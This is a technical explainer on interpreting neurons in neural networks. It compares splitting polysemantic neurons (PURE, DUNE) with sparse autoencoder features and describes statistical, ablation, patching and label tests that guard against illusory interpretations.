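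PURE takes the 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly. For each image, it multiplies every upstream unit's activation by its gradient, the rate at which the neuron's activation changes with that unit's. K-means then sorts the images into two groups based on these products. One neuron's images separated into shaggy dogs and mazes, and another's into lipstick and wild boars.

Dreyer and colleagues measured the gain by using CLIP to compare image crops within and between groups. PURE's groups were more distinct than groups based on whole-layer activations, and almost as distinct as groups made by clustering the crops themselves with DINOv2. The results were similar with three, four or five groups. However, no people judged the groups, and using a fixed number of groups also splits neurons that have only one concept. PURE is also awkward to display because it assigns each image to a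 single group. If a picture shows a dog in a maze, the neuron's whole activation would appear in either the dog column or the maze column.

### Dividing a neuron's weights with DUNE

*DUNE* starts from the same assumption about upstream units but produces sub-units that add up exactly to the original neuron. The procedure is:

1. **Collect strong activations.** Find the positions in the reference dataset where the neuron's activation is highest. The main image experiment used 400,000 positions per neuron.
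2. **Compute contributions.** At each position, multiply every upstream activation by its weight. Scale the resulting list to length 1, so that only the pattern matters and not its strength.
3. **Cluster the contributions.** Group the patterns with HDBSCAN, and use a weighted average as the typical pattern of each cluster.
4. **Divide the weights.** Create one sub-unit per cluster. If an upstream unit matters clearly more to some clusters than to the others, their sub-units share its weight equally. Otherwise, all the sub-units get an equal part.

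A margin between 0.05 and 1 sets how much larger a contribution must be to count as "clearly more". At a margin of 0.5, the contribution must be more than twice as large in the winning clusters as in any other. The method tries 20 margins for each neuron and keeps the one that best separates the clusters.

Suppose a neuron adds up three weighted inputs and a constant, called the bias, of −1. Texts about databases give the upstream activations (3, 0, 1), and texts about cricket give (0, 4, 1). With a margin of 0.5, the weights divide like this:

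| | Upstream unit 1 | Upstream unit 2 | Upstream unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution, databases | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Contribution, cricket | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Databases, scaled to length 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Cricket, scaled to length 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Weight in the database sub-unit | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weight in the cricket sub-unit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Upstream unit 3 matters slightly more to cricket, but 0.24 is less than twice 0.16, so the two sub-units share its weight. DUNE divides the bias in proportion to the average share of the weights that each sub-unit receives. Here both averages are one half, so each sub-unit gets −0.5. The sums are then:

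| Input | Upstream activations | Original neuron | Database sub-unit | Cricket sub-unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 3, 0, 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Cricket | 0, 4, 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 3, 4, 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Neither, but unit 3 is very active | 0, 0, 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The last two columns always add up to the original, because the divided weights and biases do. The split shows both concepts when they occur together, which PURE's grouping cannot do. In the last row, however, a reader would still see moderate activity for databases and cricket in an input that contains neither.

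The sub-units are guaranteed to add up to the neuron's value only before the nonlinear function. If two sub-units have the values 3 and −2, the neuron's sum is 1, and ReLU leaves it at 1. Applying ReLU to each sub-unit first would give 3 and 0, for a total of 3. The heatmap should therefore show the sub-units before the nonlinear function and use a two-sided colour scale.

Gated neurons are harder to split because they multiply two sums. Dividing the weights of both sums would create cross terms, such as the database part of the gate times the cricket part of the up sum. A builder could divide only the up sum, since SiLU(gate) × (up₁ + up₂) splits exactly into two parts, but both parts would share the same gate. *DUNE* avoids the problem in language models by splitting the outputs of the MLP block, which are plain weighted sums, instead of its hidden units.

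### Evidence that the sub-units are easier to interpret

An exact sum says nothing about whether the sub-units represent concepts, since any division of the weights would also add up. The main test in *DUNE* used the last layer of DINOv2-B/14, an image model, and produced about eight sub-units per original unit. The table compares them with the original units, three kinds of SAE of the same size, and Semi-NMF, another way to break activations into parts:

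| Method | Coherence of top images | Prediction from one concept | Share of variation preserved | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 100% | 84.3% |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 57.2% | 78.3% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.6 | 8.1 | 99.97% | 84.3% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 84.8% | 81.3% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 100% | 84.3% |

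The coherence score measures how similar the 100 images that most strongly activate a unit are to each other. The prediction score is the correlation between a unit's activations and those predicted from a single concept, so it also covers weaker responses. A random division of the weights scored only 35.7 for coherence and 13.4 for prediction, so DUNE's improvement does not come simply from having more units.

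DUNE's lead on the prediction score is small. The coherence score should be interpreted with care because it compares images in the model's own activation space. Directions made by clustering raw activations, much as O'Mahony and colleagues did, scored 80.1 on coherence but only 25.7 on prediction. Semi-NMF ranked above DUNE when three vision-language models compared sets of images, although it preserves much less of the original activations.

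The advantage also varies between models. In the larger DINOv2-L/14, DUNE's prediction score was 30.2, against 37.2 for the Archetypal SAE. In ConvNeXtV2, splitting raised the score only from 18.2 to 18.5, while the Matching Pursuit SAE reached 33.0. DUNE guarantees exact values, but the builder has to check in each model whether the new columns are clearer.

A steering experiment gives some evidence that sub-units have separate functions. The researchers tried to remove one object from a model's image captions while keeping the others. The best DUNE setting removed the target from 69% of captions and kept 56% of the other objects, compared with 53% and 60% for the best SAE setting. DUNE did better on the product of the two percentages, but it still lost 44% of the objects it should have kept.

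The results for language models are more mixed. In layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google, *DUNE* reports these scores for the original MLP outputs, one of the best SAEs and the sub-units:

| Test | Original outputs | BatchTopK SAE | DUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a description predict which texts activate the unit? | 62.1 | 80.7 | 75.9 |
| Can a language model find the passage that does not belong? | 20.3 | 27.8 | 20.8 |
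| Can a text encoder recognise activating passages? | 66.9 | 83.0 | 69.5 |
| Does a description predict the strength of activations? | 1.5 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Share of variation preserved | 100% | 94.3% | 100% |

DUNE scores highest only on predicting strength, and SAEs scored higher on that task in another layer of Gemma and in Qwen3 0.6B. DUNE's score for finding the odd passage is close to the 20% expected from guessing among five passages.

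Weak activations explain part of the gap. DUNE's sub-units are slightly active on most texts, and the first three tests count even very weak activations. Counting only activations above 25% of each sub-unit's maximum raised DUNE's score on the first test to 85.5, the highest of any method at that threshold. A heatmap of sub-units should leave out weak cells, or at least offer a threshold that hides them.

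### Three neurons become 67 columns

Three outputs of the same Gemma layer show what the splits look like in practice. The researchers call these outputs neurons:

| Neuron | Description before splitting (score) | Sub-units | Sub-units with descriptions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 139 | Software development and troubleshooting (0.64) | 24 | 8 | Font styles, Middle East politics, biological terms, dates in error logs |
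| 331 | Chemical processes and production (0.79) | 19 | 4 | Error messages, text encoding, debut albums, cell types |
| 543 | Mathematical limits and infinity (0.93) | 24 | 6 | Wailing sounds, sports statistics, copyright notices, mathematical notation |

Many of these sub-units have recognisable themes that the original descriptions leave out. The original description of neuron 543 had a high score of 0.93 for predicting activating texts, yet those texts include a passage about a chicken restaurant.

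The number of sub-units can differ from the number of concepts. For example, three of the eight described sub-units of neuron 139 concern code (the first lines of scripts, HTML tags and font styles). The number also depends on the clustering settings, which the researchers adjusted until the layer had about 25 sub-units per neuron, to match the size of the SAEs. Larger minimum clusters would split the same neurons into fewer parts. Of the 67 sub-units, 49 have no published description, so readers can't tell from the examples how many are clear.

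Splitting every neuron makes the grid too wide. This layer's 640 outputs fit on a 1,920-pixel-wide screen at three pixels each. Splitting them into an average of 25.7 sub-units each would produce about 16,400 columns, more than eight per pixel. Neighbouring sub-units would blur into a single shade, and the reader would again be unable to tell the concepts apart.

DUNE splits each neuron independently, so sub-units of different neurons may also represent the same concept. A concept such as copyright notices could appear in dozens of columns, and a row could show many activations even though the text contains only one concept. Merging similar columns would make the grid narrower but give up the exact sums.

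A heatmap works better if it first shows the original columns and lets the reader open one at a time. Each can expand into columns for the few sub-units with the strongest activations and one column for the rest, which keeps the list short and preserves the neuron's sum. If that sum is 6.0 and two sub-units account for 4.1 and 1.2, the remaining column shows 0.7. Large positive and negative values can cancel in the remainder, so the display should also give its largest positive and negative parts.

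DUNE needs no training, but splitting the last layer of DINOv2-B/14 took 26 to 30 hours on one high-end GPU, with code that the researchers describe as unoptimised. Splitting only the neurons that a test has flagged would save most of this time.

### Replacing neurons with learned features

A sparse autoencoder replaces all of a layer's columns at once. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into feature activations f. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives the formula:

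f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix of weights, b_pre and b_enc are lists of constants, and g is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. A decoder multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction and adds the results to approximate x. Training adjusts the weights so that the approximation is close and only a few features are active on any input.

The earlier example with two neurons and three concepts shows how this works. Concept A points along (1, 0), B along (0.71, 0.71) and C along (0, 1). A simple hand-made encoder measures how far the activations extend in each direction, subtracts 0.71 and applies ReLU. The decoder multiplies each feature by 3.41 to restore the original scale:

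| Input | Neurons | Features A, B, C | Reconstructed neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0.29, 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0.71, 0.71 | 0, 0.29, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| C | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.29 | 0, 1 |
| B at half strength | 0.35, 0.35 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A and C together | 1, 1 | 0.29, 0.71, 0.29 | 2.71, 2.71 |

For single concepts at full strength, the features are much easier to read than the neurons, because each row has only one active cell. But a weak B disappears, and A and C together also activate B. A trained SAE would usually make smaller errors than those in this example, but it still could not distinguish A and C together from a strong B.

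The image experiments in *DUNE* show the same trade-off in trained SAEs. The JumpReLU SAE preserved almost all of the variation, but its features were less coherent than the original units. The Matching Pursuit SAE had much more coherent features but preserved only about 90% of the variation. A heatmap of features should therefore include a strip showing the reconstruction error for each input, because the coloured cells leave out much of what the layer computed when that error is large.

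Learned features have other faults. One concept may split into several features, as with sub-units. A narrow feature may also absorb part of a broader one. For example, a feature for French might stay inactive on recipes written in French because another feature activates on them instead, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the text isn't in French.

Features also depend on the training run. *DUNE* compares SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points. The average similarity between matched features was 87% for the Archetypal SAE, 59% for the BatchTopK SAE and 51% for the Matryoshka SAE. Feature 500 in one SAE has no connection with feature 500 in another, and even its closest match may represent something else. The caption should therefore name the exact SAE.

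### Whether features separate concepts better

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared learned features with the original units of the language model Gemma-2-2B. For each unit, they measured how much its distribution of activations differs between labelled concepts. Their separability score is the Jensen–Shannon distance, scaled to run from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap):

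D = √(JSD / log₂ k), where JSD = H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)

Here k is the number of concepts, fᵢ is the distribution for concept i, M is the average of these distributions, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is.

Suppose a unit's activation is either high or low, and it is high on 80% of texts about sport and 20% of texts about business. The average of the two distributions is half high and half low, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each distribution on its own has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The score is √(1 − 0.72) = 0.53, so even a moderate score can reflect a fairly clear difference between the topics.

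Averaged over all units, the scores were:

| Dataset | Original units | SAE with 16,000 features | SAE with 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The features separate the concepts better on all five datasets, and the larger SAE does best, but some polysemanticity remains. Fereidouni and colleagues also listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of the original units on these lists appeared on all four. With the smaller SAE, the share fell to about 18%, which still leaves many shared columns.

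A unit can have a high separability score and still respond to more than one concept. For example, if a unit's activation is always near 1 on sport and always near 3 on business, its score is 1 although both concepts activate it. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest that such a unit could still count as monosemantic because its value identifies the concept. But a heatmap would show the unit with one medium cell and one dark cell, and a reader would need the legend to interpret them.

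The scoring rule may also favour SAEs. A unit scores 1 if all of its activations belong to a single concept, so a feature that is active on only one text in the dataset scores 1 whatever it represents. Such rare features are more likely in a large, sparse set than among units that are always active. Requiring a minimum number of activations before scoring a feature would be fairer.

When the researchers tried to remove a concept from the model, the benefit of using SAE features depended on the method. Reducing each activation according to how likely it was to come from the target concept worked better on SAE features in 38 of 40 comparisons, but setting whole units to zero worked better on them in only 19. This fits the overlap figures, because many individual features still carry information about several concepts.

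### Browsing thousands of features

A grid of 65,000 features would put about 34 columns in each pixel of a screen 1,920 pixels wide. But on average only 93 features in the larger SAE are active at once, so a short list for each input is more practical than a grid. The list can show each active feature's label and strength and link to a page about it. Neuronpedia lets users browse features this way.

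*Sparse Transformer* (2026) has a useful layout for such pages. Its dashboards describe neurons in a language model built as a testbed for interpretability, but they would work for features too. Each dashboard shows texts from several activation levels, the tokens that best match the unit's input weights, and the tokens that its output weights make more or less likely. Readers can therefore compare what activates the unit with how it affects the model's predictions.

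The paper presents dashboards for 20 randomly chosen neurons and concludes that the model's neurons encode clear, specific concepts. Random selection makes this better evidence than a few hand-picked examples. But even if all 20 are clear, up to about 14% of the model's neurons could be polysemantic without that result being surprising.

### The case for keeping the neurons

The original neurons' values are exactly those the model uses, so keeping them avoids reconstruction error and the need to train a second network. A builder can also follow the same neuron during training, whereas an SAE would need retraining or checking as the model changes.

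Recent evidence suggests neurons are also a better starting point than many researchers assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a study from Transluce, tested how many units Llama 3.1 8B needs for a simple task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". The researchers ranked the units by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones and fixed the others at their average activations.

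They measured the result with a faithfulness score:

faithfulness = (result with the kept units − result with no units) / (result of the full model − result with no units)

The "result" is how much higher the model scores the right verb form than the wrong one. If the difference is 4.0 in the full model, 0 with every unit fixed and 3.8 with the kept units, faithfulness is 0.95. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, counting the same neuron at two positions in the text as two units. About the same number of SAE features was needed.

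Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they treated the outputs of the MLP block as neurons. The Transluce researchers used the block's hidden units instead and needed about 100 times fewer neurons. They suspect this is because the hidden units, unlike the outputs, form a privileged basis. A better method of ranking the units closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

This difference also matters for the other studies. The language experiments in *DUNE* start from MLP outputs, and Fereidouni and colleagues start from coordinates of a layer's hidden state. Both show improvements over these columns, which have less reason to be meaningful than MLP hidden units, so neither shows that sub-units or learned features are clearer than those hidden units. The PRISM study compared neurons with features and favoured the neurons, but the two came from different models.

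The neurons in a small circuit aren't necessarily monosemantic, however. A neuron can be essential for choosing a verb and also respond to cricket. In a second task, the Transluce researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a large effect and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. One neuron in the group for Dallas responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group for the answer, Austin, responds to words ending in "un". These neurons help with the task, but labelling their columns "Dallas" or "Austin" would be misleading.

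Some single neurons did have a consistent effect. The researchers tested 50 similar questions, and in most cases they could make the model name the state instead of its capital by changing the strength of one neuron associated with state capitals.

Transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a whole MLP block's computation, may also have features that overlap with the original neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) claims in its subtitle that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, a builder could use the original neurons for some columns and avoid the transcoder's approximation, so it would be worth comparing each feature with its closest neuron before replacing the layer.

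### Choosing whether to mark, split or replace

The choice depends mainly on the reader's question and on whether the values have to be exact:

| Situation | Best choice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The reader needs an overview of a layer's original activations | Keep the neurons and mark the polysemantic ones | Marked columns remain ambiguous |
| A few important neurons have several concepts, and each is a plain weighted sum | Split those neurons with DUNE and open their sub-units on request | Some sub-units may be duplicates or have no clear meaning |
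| The important neurons are gated hidden units | Keep and mark them, with the four sign combinations in the detail panel | No tested method splits them exactly |
| The reader wants to know which concepts an input contains, and a well-tested SAE exists for the layer | Replace the neurons with a list of active features | Reconstruction error, and features that change between training runs |
| The reader wants to trace how the model performs one task | Keep the hidden units and show only those with a large effect | The selected neurons may have other meanings outside the task |
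| The model is still training, or nobody has trained an SAE for it | Keep and mark the neurons | The marks need checking as the model changes |

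## Testing what the display seems to show

Whether the columns of a heatmap are neurons, sub-units or learned features, a pattern in the grid is only a hypothesis about the network. An analyst can test it with four checks:

| Check | Error it catches | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Change the dataset | The pattern comes from the reference dataset | The top examples have a different theme on other text |
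| Compare with chance | Random data would produce a similar pattern | Random directions or shuffled labels score as high as the neuron |
| Test the effect | The neuron responds to the concept, but the model doesn't rely on the response | Changing the activation affects the output no more than changing a random neuron's |
| Test the label | The description is too broad, too narrow or incomplete | Predictions based on the description fail on new inputs |

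This order saves work, because there is little point in measuring the effect of a neuron whose pattern disappears on different text.

### Changing the dataset

Neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT seems to have three different meanings, depending on the text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this by reading the sentences that activate it most in three collections:

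| Collection | Sentences | Top examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | 164,246 | Ask what a song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 58,645 | Describe an event and begin with its date |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie |

A page of examples from any one collection would look convincing. An analyst who saw only the Quora questions would label the neuron "meanings of songs", and further Quora questions would probably confirm the label.

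To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a random sample of Wikipedia sentences as a fourth collection and prepared sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron. Others contained the top sentences for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set, without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random:

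| Source of the set | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 | 2 |
| Random directions | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 | 11 |

Shi and colleagues point out that the study gives no confidence intervals. A standard calculation gives intervals of about 59% to 93% for neurons, 65% to 93% for random directions and 4% to 32% for random sentences. The samples are large enough to show that top-activating sentences share more patterns than random ones, but too small to rule out a moderate difference between neurons and random directions. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

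One of the three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues propose is that each collection covers a narrow range of language. A simple classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from using BERT's activations, so the top sentences of different collections lie in different regions of the activation space. When the researchers compared two collections on the same neuron, the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all of one collection's top ten activations were higher than the other's. A reader can see this difference only if the display prints the activation values.

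Another cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentence that lies furthest in some direction usually has close neighbours on the same subject, and these also rank near the top. The top ten can then share a subject even if the direction has no meaning, which would explain why random directions did as well as neurons. The researchers checked this by comparing the distances among a neuron's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the overlap was 0.026 when annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 when they hadn't. The difference is statistically significant, but both values are close to zero, so the result only weakly supports the researchers' view that the patterns come mainly from clusters of similar sentences.

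Finally, annotators see patterns that may not exist. The six annotators differed widely, from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

BERT's neurons still carry some consistent information. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether each of 915 common words became steadily more or less frequent across five bands of a neuron's activation. This happened for 23% to 30% of word–neuron pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% in all four. By chance, it would happen for 1.7% of pairs in one collection and almost never in all four. Ten top sentences are too few to show such a trend.

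The study is narrow. Its "neurons" are residual-stream coordinates of one older model, and there is less reason to interpret these individually than MLP neurons. The researchers examined two earlier layers only informally. No one appears to have published a replication with human annotators and the MLP neurons of a current model.

The closest evidence concerns "hallucination neurons". In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons predict when it will hallucinate, or give a fluent but false answer. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers to pick out a few predictive neurons in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each classifier on one subject, such as law, finance or science, and tested it on the others. The average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.783 on the same subject and 0.563 on a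 different one. In one model, a classifier trained on computer code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so activity that indicated false answers about code tended to indicate correct answers to moral questions. Some of these scores are based on as few as 26 questions.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, compared the selected neurons themselves. In Gemma 3 4B, the procedure picked 10 of the model's 348,160 MLP neurons on trivia questions, 8 on biomedical questions and 4 on questions from web searches. The trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, the trivia and web sets shared one, and the biomedical and web sets shared none. The dataset therefore determines much of the selection, but not all of it, since four shared neurons are far more than chance would produce. Neither study had people read examples, so they support the general warning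 about datasets but do not repeat the BERT experiment.

Even a large reference dataset can miss what activates a unit. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an SAE feature for which Neuronpedia stored 45 examples, most dominated by the word "the". When the researchers tried the model's whole vocabulary in short template sentences, 22 tokens activated the feature, and none of them appeared in the 45 examples. This kind of scan is a useful addition for neurons too, although short templates will miss any neuron that needs a longer context.

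Before accepting a label, the analyst should try at least two more collections that differ in subject and style, then rank all the texts together. If one theme dominates the combined ranking, the others may be weak responses or artefacts. If several themes reach similar activations, the neuron may be polysemantic, but the analyst should compare the result with chance before drawing that conclusion.

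### Comparing with chance

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified regions that seemed to respond to emotion, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a heatmap. The researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. They coloured each cell of a grid whose activity correlated with the review's sentiment at the usual 5% significance level, and some cells met that threshold.

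If a test wrongly calls a neuron selective 1% of the time, a heatmap of a layer with 11,000 neurons, one per column, will have about 110 columns that look selective by chance. If the rows are ten classes and each cell is tested separately, about 1,100 cells will look selective by chance. Sorting the columns by selectivity also moves many of these false positives to the most prominent part of the display.

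How much this matters depends on how many neurons pass. If 600 pass, up to 110 (18%) may have passed by chance, and if 120 pass, nearly all may have. Two corrections are common. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a 5% level becomes 0.05/11,000, or about 0.0000045. This makes even one false result unlikely but misses many real ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false results among those that pass, and suits a display that only has to suggest candidates. Vaddi and Vaddi applied it to 60 classifiers tested on their own subjects, and 57 passed.

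The analyst also needs to know what chance looks like. There are several ways to find out, and they answer different questions:

| Comparison | What changes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Each text gets another text's label | Does the neuron's activity depend on the labelled concept? |
| Random directions | A random mixture of neurons replaces the neuron | Does this neuron show the pattern better than other directions in the layer? |
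| Random weights | An untrained copy replaces the network | Did training produce the pattern? |
| Held-out inputs | New texts replace those used to find the pattern | Did the analyst pick out an accident? |

For the first three, the analyst repeats the comparison B times and calculates

p = (1 + number of comparisons that score at least as high as the neuron) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 shuffles reaches the neuron's score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. Meeting the Bonferroni level for 11,000 neurons would take about 220,000 shuffles. Keeping only the highest score in the whole layer from each shuffle requires fewer. A neuron that beats these maxima in all of 1,000 shuffles has p = 1/1,001, which already accounts for the number of neurons.

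Shuffling has to treat each text as a unit. Tokens in the same text have related activations, so shuffling labels between individual tokens makes chance results look rarer than they are. Shuffling also cannot reveal a confounding property, such as tables that appear in every cricket report.

To make a random direction, the analyst gives each neuron in the layer a random weight. Always-on neurons such as n4 in the earlier matrix would dominate the result, so it is better to standardise the columns first. In the BERT study, single neurons lost their apparent advantage when compared with random directions.

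Comparing a result with untrained networks is a stricter test than comparing it with guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment with classifiers that predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. In every layer, the classifiers did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers using activations from 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, which a classifier can use. When the classifiers predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The researchers warn that the other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the representation of each word.

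Learned features need the same comparisons. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) fixed parts of their autoencoders at random values and still got an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can score close to those trained on trained networks. PRISM's checks with descriptions from the wrong neurons showed the same problem for labels. A high score therefore means little until the analyst knows what a random unit would get.

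Testing on held-out inputs is the easiest way to guard against chance results. If an analyst selects neurons using half of the texts and 110 pass by chance, only about one of those should pass again on the other half. But both halves share the peculiarities of the collection they come from, so this check cannot replace testing on a different dataset.

### Testing whether the neuron matters

A neuron can respond reliably to a concept and have almost no influence on the model. What it adds to the residual stream is its activation multiplied by its list of output weights:

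| | Activation | Length of output weights | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright neuron | 6.0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Dim neuron | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The first neuron appears 12 times as strong as the second on a heatmap, but the second changes the residual stream about six times as much. A grid of contributions therefore shows influence better than a grid of activations, but it is still incomplete. Another neuron may cancel a contribution by adding an equal and opposite vector, or later layers may not respond to the contribution.

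Ablation directly measures a neuron's effect on the model's output. The analyst fixes the neuron's activation at zero or at its average, runs the model again and records how the output changes. The average is usually safer, because changing an always-on neuron's activation from 40 to zero gives later layers an input they never normally receive, and the analyst can learn little from the resulting damage about what the neuron's variation does. The analyst should measure the change separately on inputs with each supposed concept and on inputs with neither, and repeat the test on random neurons from the same layer.

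A neuron's activity can predict a behavior, such as hallucination, that the neuron barely affects. In three of their models, Vaddi and Vaddi set the neurons that best predicted false answers to zero. The rate of false answers changed by 0.0019, or about two answers in 1,000, which was not statistically significant. Tripling the activations had a similarly small effect, and changing random neurons had almost none. The researchers conclude that these neurons are markers of hallucination but don't control it.

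Cavus and colleagues report a significant effect in a similar test, but their numbers are less clear. Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Doing the same to random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so the selected neurons lowered it by only one percentage point more. The published significance test compares suppressing the selected neurons with leaving the model unchanged, not with suppressing random neurons. The drop in accuracy is also surprising, because removing neurons that cause false answers should raise it.

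A neuron may be relevant even if ablating it has no effect, since other neurons may do the same job. Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma correlated strongly (above 0.7) with at least one neuron outside the selection. Some parts of a network also become active only when another part stops working. If an ablation has no effect, the analyst should repeat it with the most closely correlated neurons included.

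Patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it with two prompts. The analyst runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the component's own. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably helps the model recall where landmarks are. Patching is more specific than ablation because it can show that an activation carries a particular piece of information.

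Analysts can also patch a single direction, such as a concept vector, and leave the rest of the layer alone. Makelov and colleagues show that this can create an effect that the model does not normally use. In a simplified case, a layer has two numbers. The first differs between the prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second would change the answer, but it is zero on both prompts. The analyst patches along the direction (0.71, 0.71), which mixes the two:

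| | Number that later layers ignore | Number that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Colosseum prompt | −1 | 0 |
| Colosseum prompt after patching | 0 | 1 |

The Eiffel Tower activation extends 0.71 along the direction and the Colosseum activation −0.71. Patching adds the difference, 1.41, times the direction to the Colosseum activation, which raises both numbers by 1. The first number supplies the difference between the prompts, but the answer changes because of the second number, whose effect neither prompt had used. The changed answer is therefore misleading evidence that the direction stores the location.

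MLP layers are especially prone to this illusion because many directions in them have no effect. GPT-2's MLP blocks turn 3,072 hidden units into 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions do not affect later layers. The risk is greatest when an algorithm searches for the direction with the largest effect. In one experiment, such a search found a direction that seemed to encode the position of names in a sentence, even though the MLP layer it was in contributed almost nothing to the task.

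Patching a single neuron can also mislead, though the risk is lower than with a direction found by search. If two neurons normally cancel each other out, changing only one produces an effect that the pair never had. Patching the whole layer as well helps detect this problem. If patching one neuron or direction has a large effect and patching the whole layer has almost none, the analyst has probably disturbed a balance instead of finding where the model stores the concept.

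### Testing the label

A label is useful if someone can use it to predict the neuron's activations on inputs that weren't used to write it. For a neuron with two supposed concepts, the new inputs should include texts with only the first concept, only the second, both and neither. This matters because, as *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports, methods that rely on top-activating examples almost always describe only a learned feature's dominant concept when it also has a weaker one.

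The test should also include texts that share something with both concepts without containing either. If a neuron responds to databases and cricket, tables of train times would show whether it really detects tables. Researchers should write down their prediction for each group before running the model, since almost any result can seem to fit a label afterwards.

Large displays need automatic tests. One is simulation, in which a language model predicts activations from the label, as in the tests by Choi and colleagues. In a detection test, the model only has to say which passages activate the unit. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined how stable such scores are for SAE features in two language models. They measured the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, where 1 means perfectly repeatable and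 values near 0 mean that the scores are mostly noise:

| What changed between tests | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example passages | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.18 and 0.07 |
| Collection of text | 0.03 and 0.16 | 0.15 and 0.41 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 and 0.93 | 0.82 and 0.93 |

The scores depended much more on which passages were drawn for the test than on how the label was worded. The average over all features stayed fairly steady, which hid this variation, but the ten highest-scoring features on one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten highest on another. Scores may differ between text collections partly because some features respond only to certain kinds of text. That cannot explain the differences between draws from the same collection. Although the study didn't include neurons, the same tests are used on them, so an analyst should score each label on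 several draws and report the range.

There are few figures for how often neuron labels pass. The best-known count dates from 2023, when researchers used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. According to the overview *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the descriptions of more than 1,000 neurons predicted activations with a correlation of at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions did not capture what the neurons do. There seems to be no comparable count for current models. In three newer models, the refined explanations by Liu and colleagues averaged below 0.8 in every layer tested.

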